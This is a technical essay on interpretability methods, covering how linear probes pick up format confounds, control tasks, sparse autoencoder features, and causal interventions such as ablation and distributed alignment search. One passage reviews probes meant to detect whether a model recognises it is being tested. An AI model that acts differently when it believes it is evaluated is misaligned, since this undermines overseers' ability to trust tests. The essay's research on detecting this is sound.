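Suppose a researcher takes 500 logic puzzles from one benchmark and 500 programming tasks from another, records a model's activations at the last token of each prompt, and trains a linear probe to tell the two sets apart. The probe will almost certainly classify every new example correctly, but a short script might do the same without using the model, just by checking whether the prompt contains the word "function". The two sets differ in vocabulary, indentation, length and the form of answer required, and the activations carry information about all of these. Any one of these differences could be enough to separate the sets, and the probe's accuracy doesn't show which one it uses.

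*False Sense of Security* (2025) studied probes that detect malicious prompts. In Gemma-3-4b-it, the probes scored between 98.6% and 100% on the original prompts, but only between 8% and 25% after the researchers removed surface patterns. The probes had mostly learned trigger words and the way people phrase instructions.

### Three benchmarks, three labels

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, looked for the same problem in claims about kinds of reasoning. They gave 750 items to the model Qwen3-14B, 250 from each of three benchmarks. LogiQA 2.0 represented deduction, in which the conclusion must follow from the premises. ARC-Challenge, which contains school science questions, represented induction, or generalising from cases. αNLI represented abduction, which here means choosing the better explanation of two observations. They labelled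 each item with the benchmark it came from.

A logistic probe on the last prompt token was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% on held-out problems at layer 32 of 40. This doesn't establish that the model represents the three kinds of reasoning differently, because each kind came from a different benchmark and the probe could have been identifying the benchmark. A probe for the benchmark had identical labels, so it also scored 100%. One obvious cue is the number of possible answers, which is two in αNLI and four in the other benchmarks. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy stayed nearly perfect when the researchers compared only LogiQA with ARC. But those two still differ in subject, vocabulary and style.

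The researchers then tried to remove format from the activations. They used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small, to predict each activation from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained new probes on what remained. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for chance, and they concluded that the original separation "is entirely driven by format confounds".

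### Why the correction had to give chance

This conclusion doesn't follow, because the correction would have produced roughly the same number whatever the model represented. When a regression's only input is which benchmark a problem came from, its best prediction for the activation is the average for that benchmark. Subtracting this prediction gives every benchmark an average of zero. Since each benchmark corresponds to a kind of reasoning, every kind of reasoning also has an average of zero.

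For example, one coordinate of the activation might detect deduction perfectly, with values of 5 and 7 on deductive problems and −1 and 1 on all others. The averages are 6 and 0. Subtracting each group's average leaves −1 and 1 in both groups, which removes the information about deduction along with the information about format.

*LEACE* (2023) introduces least-squares concept erasure, a method for deliberately removing a concept from activations. The paper proves that no linear predictor of the labels can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. This applies to linear probes trained with logistic loss, the usual objective, because that loss is convex.

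If all classes have the same average activation, no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess under a convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, a predictor's average loss over a class is at least the loss at its average prediction for that class. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction is its prediction for the average activation, which is the same for every class. Always giving that prediction therefore does at least as well. Conversely, the paper shows that if a constant guess is already optimal under logistic loss, all classes must have the same average activation.

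The regression in Sahoo and colleagues' study thus nearly erased the label they were looking for. Adding option count and response length to the regression doesn't help, because the residuals from ordinary least squares still average zero within each benchmark. With the ridge penalty, the benchmark means are almost equal rather than exactly equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC. After LEACE, an optimally fitted logistic probe gives every example the same score, so its AUROC on the fitting data is exactly 0.5.

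Giving the classes equal means also restricts only linear predictors. Sahoo and colleagues estimated that the activations for deduction, induction and abduction varied in about 20.6, 28.5 and 33.6 dimensions respectively. Subtracting each class's mean shifts its activations without changing how they are spread, so those differences would largely remain, and a nonlinear classifier might still tell the classes apart.

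Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the benchmark in the regression may remove genuine signal, and they leave a regression on only option count and response length to future work. Even if the probe still worked after that regression, it could be relying on vocabulary.

The paper has a better argument that the probe used format. ARC questions probably involve a mixture of reasoning types, so a probe that tracked the type of reasoning should disagree with some of the labels. This probe agrees with all 750, so it is more likely to be recognising the benchmark. That is a good reason to think it used format, but the activations could still contain information about the type of reasoning, which the probe did not need.

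The study's other evidence is weak. The researchers matched the model's written reasoning to descriptions of deduction, induction and abduction, and the best match agreed with the label 42.5% of the time. They take this as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way regardless of the task. But if the figure covers all 750 problems, it is more than five standard errors above chance, so the model's reasoning may well vary somewhat with the task.

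They also steered the model on problems it had got wrong, adding the difference between two class means to its activations. It then solved 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same size. Five random directions did at least as well, which gives a p-value of (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. But the test used at most 15 problems, so the gap is little more than one problem, and reaching p < 0.05 would have required beating all 20 random directions. Steering could also change the kind of reasoning without correcting a wrong answer.

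The study shows that its design can't answer the question. When each kind of reasoning has its own benchmark, the data are the same whether the model distinguishes kinds of reasoning or only benchmarks, and no statistical correction can tell the two apart. The same problem arises when logic puzzles from one source are compared with programs from another.

### A probe can fit almost any labels

Even without confounds, a linear probe can look successful because it has many adjustable parameters. A probe on activations with d coordinates has d + 1 of them, d weights and a constant. Fitting it exactly to d + 1 examples means solving d + 1 equations of the form w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ. If the examples don't all lie in one flat subset of dimension less than d, these equations have a solution for any targets yᵢ. The probe can therefore fit any assignment of the labels 1 and −1 to those examples.

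In a plane, for instance, a straight line can split three points into two groups in every possible way unless they lie on one line. No set of four points allows this. If they form a square, for example, no line separates two opposite corners from the other two. Qwen3-14B has 5,120 numbers per token, so a probe can split up to 5,121 activations in general position in every possible way. Sahoo and colleagues trained on 600 problems at a time, so they could have seen perfect training accuracy even with random labels.

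A probe that has learned labels assigned by coin toss can't predict them on new problems, so one safeguard is to test on held-out examples. Sahoo and colleagues did this and found that none of 5,000 random shufflings of the labels matched the real accuracy (p < 0.0002). This rules out overfitting, but the probe could still be detecting format, since held-out problems from the same benchmarks share the training problems' format.

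A probe can overfit and still pass a held-out test if the test examples repeat something from the training set. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, demonstrated this with parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. They devised a control task in which each word was randomly assigned one of 45 tags and kept it in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as a verb. The tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. This works on the test set because most of the words in it also appear in the training set.

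A linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly on the real task and 71.2% on a control task with arbitrary tags. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the second can learn arbitrary tags nearly as well as real ones. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. Selectivity can also change which layer seems best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

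The control task isn't a perfect baseline. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but argues that this one doesn't resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but the control task always gives it the same label. A probe does best on the control task by pure memorisation, so the comparison may reveal little about how hard the real task is.

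A control is more useful when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gave every position a fixed random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved the success rate at each position but removed any other link between activations and labels. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on the shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

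For reasoning and code, a similar control could assign each problem template a random label, shared by every problem built from it. A probe that learns these labels as easily as the real ones may just be recognising templates. But a probe could pass this test and still rely on a confound. For example, a probe that detects indentation would learn the real labels but not the random ones, so it would have high selectivity.

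A model may also pass a probing test because it has many varied features, whether or not it has learned anything relevant. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated inputs that depended on two hidden variables and passed them through networks with random, untrained weights. A linear readout recovered both variables almost perfectly from an untrained network of only about 100 units, just as it did from a trained network. But the trained and untrained networks were organised very differently. In networks of 1,024 units, the two variables accounted for only about 20% of the variance of the features before training, but 99% after training with a suitable penalty on the weights. The paper goes on to study vision models, but the same problem probably affects language models too. An untrained copy of the model being probed is a useful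 baseline, because it receives the same text but can't have learned to reason.

### Reasoning features that respond to a few words

Sparse autoencoders are also vulnerable to these problems, even though they find directions without labels. Researchers usually pick out "reasoning features" by choosing those more active on reasoning than on other text, which can let in features that respond only to words typical of reasoning.

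*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect many such features. The paper models an activation during reasoning as h = av₁ + bg. The direction v₁ represents a stable cue, such as the presence of the word "wait". The vector g varies randomly over k − 1 other directions and represents everything that differs from one piece of reasoning to the next. The autoencoder's sparsity penalty is λ times the sum of its features' absolute values.

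When the feature directions are perpendicular, this penalty moves large coefficients towards zero by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 in magnitude to zero. Suppose a = b = 1, λ = 0.4 and k − 1 = 100. The penalty reduces the cue's coefficient from 1 to 0.8. The varying part has the same total energy (squared length) on average, but spreads it over 100 directions, with a typical coefficient of 0.1. About 95% of these coefficients become zero and the rest shrink, leaving about 1% of the energy. In general, the expected remaining energy is at most b²√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2)/u, where u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b). This bound falls exponentially as the number of directions grows.

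The argument assumes that the varying part is spread evenly over all its directions, which is the least favourable case for a sparse code. If each step of reasoning used only a few directions, the penalty would do much less damage. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how autoencoders train.

The researchers ranked features by how much more active they were on worked reasoning than on ordinary web text and took the top 100 in each setting. They then found the words that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into web text that contained no reasoning, for example by adding three words at the beginning. They tried several ways of inserting the words and classed a feature as at least weakly token-driven if the strongest effect was at least 0.2 standard deviations.

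Between 45% and 90% of candidates responded in the 14 main configurations of model, layer, dataset and ranking method, and between 43% and 96% did across all 22. The paper's headline figure wrongly applies the first range to all 22. Both ranges include small effects. The share of features with a large effect (at least 0.8 standard deviations) was between 23% and 66% in the main configurations and below 10% in two older models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Isolated words therefore explain many of the candidates, but how many depends heavily on the model and the effect size required.

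Ma and colleagues tried to disprove that the features that didn't respond to inserted words detected reasoning. They had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guess what each feature detected and then write two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that should activate the feature, such as a recipe beginning "Let's break down". The other was a paraphrase of real reasoning that should leave the feature inactive. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each. None of the 248 features from the main configurations qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and neither did any of the 126 from the others.

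This test is demanding, because even a detector that was right 95% of the time could fail if an adversary had ten attempts to find a mistake. Running the same procedure on features known to track another abstract property would show how often it rejects valid ones. Still, all 374 features failed, which is a strong reason to distrust the label "reasoning feature" when contrast is the only evidence for it.

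The result has less bearing on whether a reasoning *subspace* exists. The theory assumes that one exists, and the autoencoder fails to represent it because the information is spread over many directions. Ma and colleagues tested features one at a time and explicitly left open the possibility that reasoning is distributed over many of them.

Choosing features because they differ between two classes can also exaggerate how well the classes separate. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, compared solutions that had earned high and low rewards during training. Using all 16,384 features, the two groups had a silhouette score of 0.005, where 0 means overlapping clusters and 1 means tight, well-separated ones. The score on the same data was 0.79 after the researchers kept only the features that best distinguished the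 groups and plotted the result in two dimensions.

To a large extent, those features distinguished finished solutions from unfinished ones. Among high-reward solutions, 99% contained a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of low-reward ones. A classifier given only the words of the solution reached an AUROC of 0.75 on held-out solutions. A probe for good programming could mislead in the same way by detecting whether the program has a final return statement.

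### Separating the steps of one solution

Jeong and colleagues' study of eight reasoning operations avoids the flaw that made Sahoo and colleagues' data uninterpretable. Its passages come from models' own solutions to problems in two datasets, and one solution can contain several of the operations, so the operation varies within a single dataset, prompt and answer format. Probes distinguished the operations on held-out passages in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B.

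The operations still differ in wording and in where they tend to occur, and the researchers tested a long list of such explanations. For Qwen3-8B, where the probe's AUROC was 0.937, the main results were:

| Possible confound | Test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the solution | Classifier that sees only the position | 0.718 |
| Position in the solution | Probe applied separately to each fifth of the solution | 0.916 to 0.973 |
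| Typical vocabulary | Probe applied to passages with words typical of another operation | 0.919 |
| Digits and symbols | Probe applied to passages in which these make up 50–75% of tokens | 0.917 |
| Choice of dataset | Probe applied unchanged to two new sets, GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500 | 0.938 and 0.948 |

The researchers also compared each passage with two others, one with similar words but a different operation and one with different words but the same operation. For all eight operations, the typical passage's probe scores were closer to those of the passage with the same operation. The difference was statistically clear for five operations, including deduction, but not for recall, algebra or arithmetic. The method does not separate every set of labels well. When the researchers applied it to the functions of sentences in a Harry Potter novel, such as question, assertion and speculation,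 the AUROC was only 0.665.

Position, typical vocabulary and the density of digits therefore can't fully account for the result, but subtler features of the text might. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the solutions, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 passages. Because the labels were based on the text alone, a good enough text classifier could presumably recover them without access to the probed model. The study's text-only classifier, which scored 0.849, was weak because it only counted words within the passage, while the activations also carried information from the text before it.

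*Structured but Silent* (2026) uses stronger baselines to test whether activations reveal which capabilities a query requires. On 220 queries with misleading surface cues, its probes got all three parts of the label right 60.45% of the time, compared with 35.91% to 38.64% for baselines that used word counts, short phrases or sentence embeddings from a separate model. A comparison with sentence embeddings of the whole preceding solution would considerably strengthen Jeong and colleagues' case.

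Their result doesn't contradict that of Ma and colleagues, because a direction fitted to labelled passages can combine information from many sparse features that are individually unreliable. The study also doesn't compare reasoning with code, since all its text is mathematical or scientific and no model writes a program. Nor did the researchers test whether changing activations along these directions changes how the model solves problems. The study makes it plausible that models represent what kind of step they are taking, and that a probe could find something similar when a model plans a program.

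### Designs that can tell form from function

The most reliable remedy is to choose the data so that format can't predict the label. Devbunova (2026) did this in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, which examines whether models can tell a test from ordinary use. Earlier studies compared benchmark questions with real users' requests, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova added the two missing combinations: everyday dialogue from a test dataset, and users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions. The table gives the percentage of prompts each probe classified as tests, at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

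| Training data | Test, benchmark format | Test, casual format | Real use, casual format | Real use, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first and third columns | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four columns | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The probe trained on the usual data had learned nothing useful except format. Yet a classifier using the same activations was nearly perfect once format no longer predicted the label. Sahoo and colleagues' analysis couldn't exclude this possibility, because a probe can rely on format even when the activations also contain other useful information.

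The second row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a linear probe can fit many different groupings of the columns. Each column comes from its own source or rewriting procedure, so the activations may form four distinct clusters. In three or more dimensions, a linear probe can divide four sufficiently compact clusters in general position into any two pairs. It could therefore have learned which clusters to call tests without any general notion of a test. Training a probe on a meaningless pairing, such as the first and third columns against the second and fourth, could check this. If that probe worked equally well, the 100% and 7.2% would be weak evidence about tests as such.

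For reasoning and code, the four kinds of task (prose recall, prose deduction, routine code and algorithmic code) provide the crossed design. An experimenter can avoid the problem of arbitrary pairings by training a probe to distinguish deduction from recall in prose, then testing, without retraining, whether it distinguishes algorithmic from routine code. Because the probe is trained only on prose, it can't have memorised which code tasks count as reasoning. Kutluozen and colleagues recommend the same kind of test for vision models, with a probe trained on one visual style and tested on another.

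AUROC is a better measure than accuracy here because it isn't affected when all the scores on code shift by the same amount. Suppose the probe's scores average 0 for recall and 2 for deduction, so the threshold is 1, and code raises every score by 5. Routine code then averages 5 and algorithmic code 7. The probe labels all of it as reasoning and is right half the time, although it ranks the tasks correctly.

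If the probe transfers, its success can't be due to features found only in prose. It could still be due to length or difficulty, because deduction problems and algorithmic tasks both tend to be longer and harder than their counterparts. The experimenter should therefore match lengths and include some hard recall questions. A failure to transfer is less informative, because the model may reason differently in the two forms, or the probe may have relied on some feature of the prose problems.

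Each kind of task should also come from several datasets, with whole datasets held out for testing. Splitting one dataset at random puts its style in both the training and test sets. The number of datasets then matters more than the number of problems, because a thousand puzzles from one source are closer to one independent example of a style than to a thousand. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) holds out datasets when testing probes for malicious prompts, but still reports only that adding a classification question to the prompt gives probes that transfer better. It does not claim that they detect harmfulness itself.

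Paraphrasing tests whether a result depends on particular wording. A researcher can rewrite a deduction problem without "if", "then" and "therefore", or give routine code unusual variable names, and check that the probe's output stays the same. But rewriting can introduce new cues. Some of Devbunova's rewritten requests came back with a completed "Answer:" field. The standard probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests when these requests were included, but 94–95% after she removed them, so the leftover text had been hiding much of the effect. Having the same model rewrite every problem, including those already in the right form, at least spreads the cues it adds evenly across all four kinds of task.

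## How can an intervention show what a subspace does?

An intervention can show whether a model would still reason or write code without a given subspace. Probes and measures of overlap can't show this because they leave the model's computation unchanged. In an intervention, the experimenter changes an activation partway through a run, lets the later layers continue as usual, and compares the output with that of an ordinary run.

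### Ablation, retention, patching and steering

As before, h is an activation, μ is an average activation, and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Patching requires running the model on a base input and a source input, which produce activations h_b and h_s at the chosen layer and token.

| Intervention | Activation passed on | What success can establish |
|---|---|---|
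| Ablation | μ + (I − UUᵀ)(h − μ) | Necessity: the task needs something in the subspace |
| Retention | μ + UUᵀ(h − μ) | Sufficiency: the later layers need no other variation from this layer |
| Whole-state patching | h_s | Transfer: this location carries a difference between the inputs that matters for the answer |
| Subspace patching | h_b + UUᵀ(h_s − h_b) | Transfer: the subspace carries the value of a particular variable |
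| Steering | h + αv | Control: a push along the direction v is enough to change the output |

Here "success" means that ablation destroys the ability, that retention preserves it, or that patching or steering changes the answer in the intended way.

A subspace can be sufficient for a correct answer but not necessary, or the reverse. If a model stores the conclusion of a deduction in two subspaces, either one is sufficient and neither is necessary. If it stores two premises in different subspaces and needs both, each is necessary and neither is sufficient. Even a subspace that is both necessary and sufficient may have little to do with reasoning. The model may have finished the deduction in earlier layers, and a single direction in a later layer that holds the verdict "valid" or "invalid" would then meet both conditions.

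Ablation and retention treat a subspace as present or absent, whereas patching tests which value it holds. Suppose Ann is taller than Bob in the base puzzle and shorter in the source puzzle. The experimenter copies only the subspace from the source run into the base run. If the model then answers as though Bob were taller, and the rest of its answer still fits the base puzzle, the subspace probably carries that comparison. The experimenter could also copy the subspace from a prose run into a run where the model writes a program. If the program then followed the source puzzle's comparison, prose and code would share at least that variable.

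Steering provides the least evidence about how a model normally works, because the size of the push, α, need not match values that occur in ordinary runs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions experiments that multiply a feature's value by up to 15. Steering experiments also need random directions for comparison, as in Sahoo and colleagues' test.

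### Learning which subspace to patch

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, learns the subspace to patch. The experimenter first writes down an algorithm that the model might be using, with an intermediate variable such as "who is taller". For each pair of inputs, the algorithm gives a counterfactual answer c, the one it would produce on the base input if that variable had its value from the source input. DAS then patches

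ĥ = R⁻¹[(I − D)Rh_b + DRh_s],

where R is a rotation and D is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that selects the coordinates assigned to the variable. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts R to minimise −log p(c | base input, ĥ), averaged over many pairs. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs on which the patched model gives the answer c.

The paper's smallest example shows why the rotation matters. A network decides whether two inputs, p and q, are both 1. Its hidden units compute h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q, and it answers "true" if their sum is more than 1.8. Take the base input p = 0, q = 1 and the source input p = 1, q = 1. Copying h₁ from the source run into the base run changes h₁ to 0.60 and leaves h₂ at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the answer is still "false", whereas it would have become "true" if h₁ stored p. Rotating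 the two units by 20 degrees recovers p and q as separate coordinates. Copying the coordinate for p then raises the sum to 1.88 and changes the answer to "true", matching the algorithm.

In a larger test, Geiger and colleagues trained networks to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (both equal or both unequal). DAS found subspaces for the two intermediate comparisons with an interchange accuracy of 100%, while the best alignment with individual neurons reached 73%. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns the size of the subspace as well as the rotation.

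A perfect score doesn't guarantee that the subspace holds the intended variable. Geiger and colleagues also studied a language model that classified whether one sentence followed from another that differed in a single word. DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word entailed the other, again with 100% accuracy. But a second search split that subspace almost perfectly into parts that represented the identities of the two words. The patch had transferred the words, and later layers could compute the relation from them. Similarly, a subspace that transfers the outcome of a deduction might contain only the premises.

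DAS also has a lot of freedom in a large network. On untrained networks that performed at chance, it failed when the hidden layer was small, but interchange accuracy rose when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. A good score on a language model is therefore stronger evidence if the same search fails on an untrained copy of the model.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a model answers 80% of two-choice deduction problems correctly, where guessing gives 50%, and solves 60% of code-writing problems, where guessing gives 0%. Ablating a candidate reasoning subspace R lowers the deduction score to 56% and the code-writing score to 54%. Ablating a candidate code subspace C instead lowers them to 77% and 12%.

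The raw drops aren't comparable, because deduction can fall only 30 points before it reaches chance, while code can fall 60. A normalised loss corrects for this:

loss = (intact accuracy − accuracy after ablation) / (intact accuracy − chance).

| | Loss on deduction | Loss on code writing |
|---|---|---|
| R removed | (80 − 56)/30 = 0.8 | (60 − 54)/60 = 0.1 |
| C removed | (80 − 77)/30 = 0.1 | (60 − 12)/60 = 0.8 |

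(Kean and Boix-Adsera report the complement of this measure, the share of above-chance performance that survives. The index that Saha and colleagues use takes raw accuracy, so it would be only 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18 here.)

This is a textbook double dissociation, and it would be tempting to conclude that the model writes code without using R. But suppose that three quarters of the code problems are routine and one quarter are algorithmic, and that the intact model solves 70% of the routine ones and 30% of the algorithmic ones. The average is 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 60%, as required. The same overall results could then arise in two ways:

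| | Intact | R removed, if reasoning is shared | R removed, if reasoning is form-specific | C removed, in either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose deduction | 80% | 56% | 56% | 77% |
| Routine code | 70% | 70% | 63% | 14% |
| Algorithmic code | 30% | 6% | 27% | 6% |
| All code | 60% | 54% | 54% | 12% |

If reasoning is shared, removing R makes the model lose 80% of its ability to write algorithmic code, the same share it loses on prose deduction. The overall code score still falls only slightly, because most of the test problems are routine and the model solved few of the algorithmic ones to begin with. If reasoning is form-specific, removing R does slight, general damage to both routine and algorithmic code. The overall code score alone can't distinguish these cases.

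With 100 algorithmic problems, the difference between solving 27 and solving 6 would be obvious, but a slight drop from 30 to 27 would be harder to confirm. If the runs are independent, that drop is only about half the standard error of the difference between the two scores. Comparing the same problems before and after ablation can reduce the noise.

### Losses that have other causes

Even after scores are normalised for chance, an ablation can hurt one task more than another because its outputs are longer. Suppose an ablation spoils one token in a thousand at random, whatever the task. A one-token answer to a deduction problem that was correct before would still be correct 99.9% of the time, but a 300-token program in which every token has to be right would still be correct only 0.999³⁰⁰ of the time, or 74%. This general damage would look like damage specific to code writing. A fairer comparison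 would also have the model write prose of similar length, such as a full solution in which every step has to be right.

Accuracy also misses changes that are too small to alter the model's answer. If the model gives the right answer a much higher probability than the alternatives in one task, but only a slightly higher one in another, the same disturbance can leave every answer in the first task unchanged and alter many in the second. Reporting the change in this margin, usually as log odds, helps reveal the changes that accuracy misses.

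The ablation may also damage the answer format. A model asked to reply "1" for valid and "2" for invalid may still complete the deduction but no longer match the numbers to their meanings. If it stops giving either number, its score can fall below chance and the normalised loss can exceed 1, which is a warning sign. Kean and Boix-Adsera check for such damage by giving the same multiple-choice questions with the labels 1 and 2 and again with A and B. For code, the equivalent check separates programs that fail to parse from programs that run but use the wrong method. If a model without C can explain a correct algorithm but can't close its brackets, C may matter for writing code but not for designing it.

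Later layers can also compensate for what an ablation removes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites earlier evidence of backup components that are normally inactive but become active when another component is ablated. Suppose a subspace adds 3 to the log odds of the right answer, and a backup adds 2 once the subspace is ablated. The log odds then fall by only 1. Holding the later components at their original values would reveal the direct effect of 3.

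Compensation can create a false dissociation. If both tasks use R but only code writing has a backup, ablating R harms deduction but not code writing. Ablating R at several layers makes this less likely, since a single-layer ablation also lets later layers rebuild the missing information from other tokens. But ablating more layers is likely to do more general damage.

### Activations outside the normal range

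An intervention can combine parts of activations that never normally occur together. Suppose all of a model's normal activations lie within a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Grant and colleagues proved that some coordinate patch will leave the normal region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. They also found that mean-difference patching, sparse autoencoders and Boundless DAS produced abnormal activations.

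Ablation can also give later layers combinations of values they never received in training. If two coordinates are always either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), replacing the first with its average of 0 gives (0, 1) or (0, −1). Any drop in performance may then come from the unfamiliar combination rather than from missing information. Using the value from a random input doesn't avoid this, because half the time it gives a mismatched pair such as (−1, 1).

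Some abnormal activations are harmless. A change can't affect the output if it lies in directions that have no effect on any later layer. Other abnormal activations produce the expected output through a mechanism that normal inputs don't use. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that gives a positive score only to inputs of class A, then add the average difference between the classes to activations from class B. In one of their two test cases, the score becomes positive because of a unit that normally responds to class A. In the other, it becomes positive because of a unit that is inactive on every normal input of either class. An experimenter who looked only at the output would count both as confirmation.

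An altered activation can also have no visible effect in one context but change behaviour in another, so tests on short programs could miss damage that appears in longer ones. As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS objective that pulls patched activations towards the average of normal activations with the same variable values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this term brought the patched activations closer to normal ones without reducing interchange accuracy. They caution that hidden routes may remain even when the deviations are smaller.

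### The subspace-patching illusion

Makelov and colleagues describe how a patch can succeed through a normally inactive route. Their simplest network copies a number x into two of three hidden units, so h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x. The unit h₁ is *disconnected* because its output weight is 0. The unit h₂ has a nonzero weight but is *dormant*, meaning it is 0 for every input, so only h₃ carries x to the output.

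The base input 1 gives h = (1, 0, 1), and the source input 5 gives h = (5, 0, 5). Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activation and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the experimenter had replaced h₃ with its source value, although the patch left h₃ unchanged. The patch uses the difference between the inputs in the disconnected unit, h₁, to activate the dormant unit, h₂.

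Feed-forward blocks in transformers have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the order of two names in sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to", where the right completion is "Anna". They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A 100% reduction would remove the preference on average, and a larger one would reverse it.

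| What they patched at layer 8 | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that activation | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

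Replacing everything in the feed-forward block slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but replacing one direction within the block removed almost half of that preference. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of its effect. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in the same test. Makelov and colleagues consider it a success for DAS, partly because its location fits earlier work on how GPT-2 does this task.

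Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They regard the effects it describes as facts about the geometry of distributed representations, which a good method should discover. They also argue that removing the disconnected part can make a genuine direction look illusory, and demonstrate this with h₃ in the three-unit network. Directions whose effects cancel out in the output, such as (0, −1, 2), are disconnected too. Removing the disconnected part from (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this shorter vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5.

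This counterexample depends on not rescaling the remaining vector to length 1. Makelov and colleagues do rescale it, because they patch the subspace it spans, and the output is then 5. But the illusory direction also gives 5 when rescaled, because the output of such a small network depends on only one direction. The test therefore can't single out the illusory direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the genuine and illusory directions.

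The objections to the GPT-2 results are stronger. The feed-forward direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find anything. They add that the preference for the right name can fall by about 50% when its probability drops only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components normally contribute to an answer, so one that removes half the preference matters even if it changes few answers alone. In a further experiment, on factual recall, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues rightly object that such a direction may not generalise.

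The dispute is partly about what a patch is supposed to show. A dormant route does not undermine the claim that a direction *can* control the answer, but the contrast between −8% and 46.7% is a serious problem for the claim that the model normally uses that direction.

### Why a part can do more than the whole

Even in the residual stream, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain how this happens in *Whose Effect Is It?*. Let Δ = h_s − h_b, and let w be the gradient of the output, which measures how sensitive the output is to each coordinate. For small changes, patching the whole state changes the output by w·Δ, and patching along a unit vector d changes it by (w·d)(d·Δ). The effects of a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole state, so one direction can exceed the whole only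 if the others together move the output the opposite way.

For example, let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state changes the output by 1. Patching only the direction halfway between Δ and w changes it by 1.207, and patching only the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the whole state because patching it also changes the second coordinate, which didn't differ between the inputs. If w is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching the halfway direction changes the output by 0.5. This is a pure case of the illusion that Makelov and colleagues describe.

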